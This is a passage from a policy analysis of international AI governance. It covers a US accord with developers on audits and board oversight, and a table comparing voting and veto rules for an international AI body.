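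The United States has chosen oversight inside each company. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the September 2026 accord as self-regulation with independent audits and internal controls. At a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These arrangements avoid the problem of rivals voting on each other, but they leave each company's board to decide what to do about a bad audit.

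Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each of the two leading states. Their second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, focuses on constraints that states can verify, report and audit independently. In an agreement between two states, majority and unanimity rules both require two votes, so the choice between them matters only once a third member joins.

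The table compares what each device would do in an AI body. If the rule comes from an AI draft, the draft's name appears with the device.

| Device | Who votes, and what passes | If there is no decision | When members join | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small council with vetoes (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, both agreeing | Training runs do not start; rules stay as they are | No change, unless they get council seats and vetoes | Either state can block an emergency measure after 30 days |
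| Council majority for technical changes (*Article XIV*) | A majority of the executive council | Definitions stay as they are | One council member can no longer block a change once there are three | A majority can also loosen the limits |
| Signatures on chips (Aarne and Petrie) | Every named approver, or *k* of *n* votes | Old rules continue, then expire unless enough approvers extend them | New rules become harder to pass; abuse of extensions becomes harder too | The approver most tolerant of risk limits how strict the rules are |
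| Votes by investment (Forethought) | A majority of equity; two thirds for major decisions | Runs above the limit do not start | The American share stays at 52% | The largest investor may control even major decisions |
| A majority in each class | Separate majorities of developer states and other states | The proposal fails | Little change within a class; each new class adds delay | With two developer states, each has a veto |
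| Silence counts as consent | Passes unless enough members object | The proposal passes | A fractional limit adjusts; a single veto becomes more of an obstacle | Members who pay no attention let harmful models through |
| Halt stands until members lift it | A set number of votes to restart | The model stays off | Depends on the number needed to restart | Safe models stay off when members are absent |
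| Developers' board | Rival companies | Depends on whether they wait for the vote | More competitors with a reason to refuse | Conflicts of interest and competition law |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, with advice from states and experts | The model stays on sale | One more adviser on the board | One institution decides |
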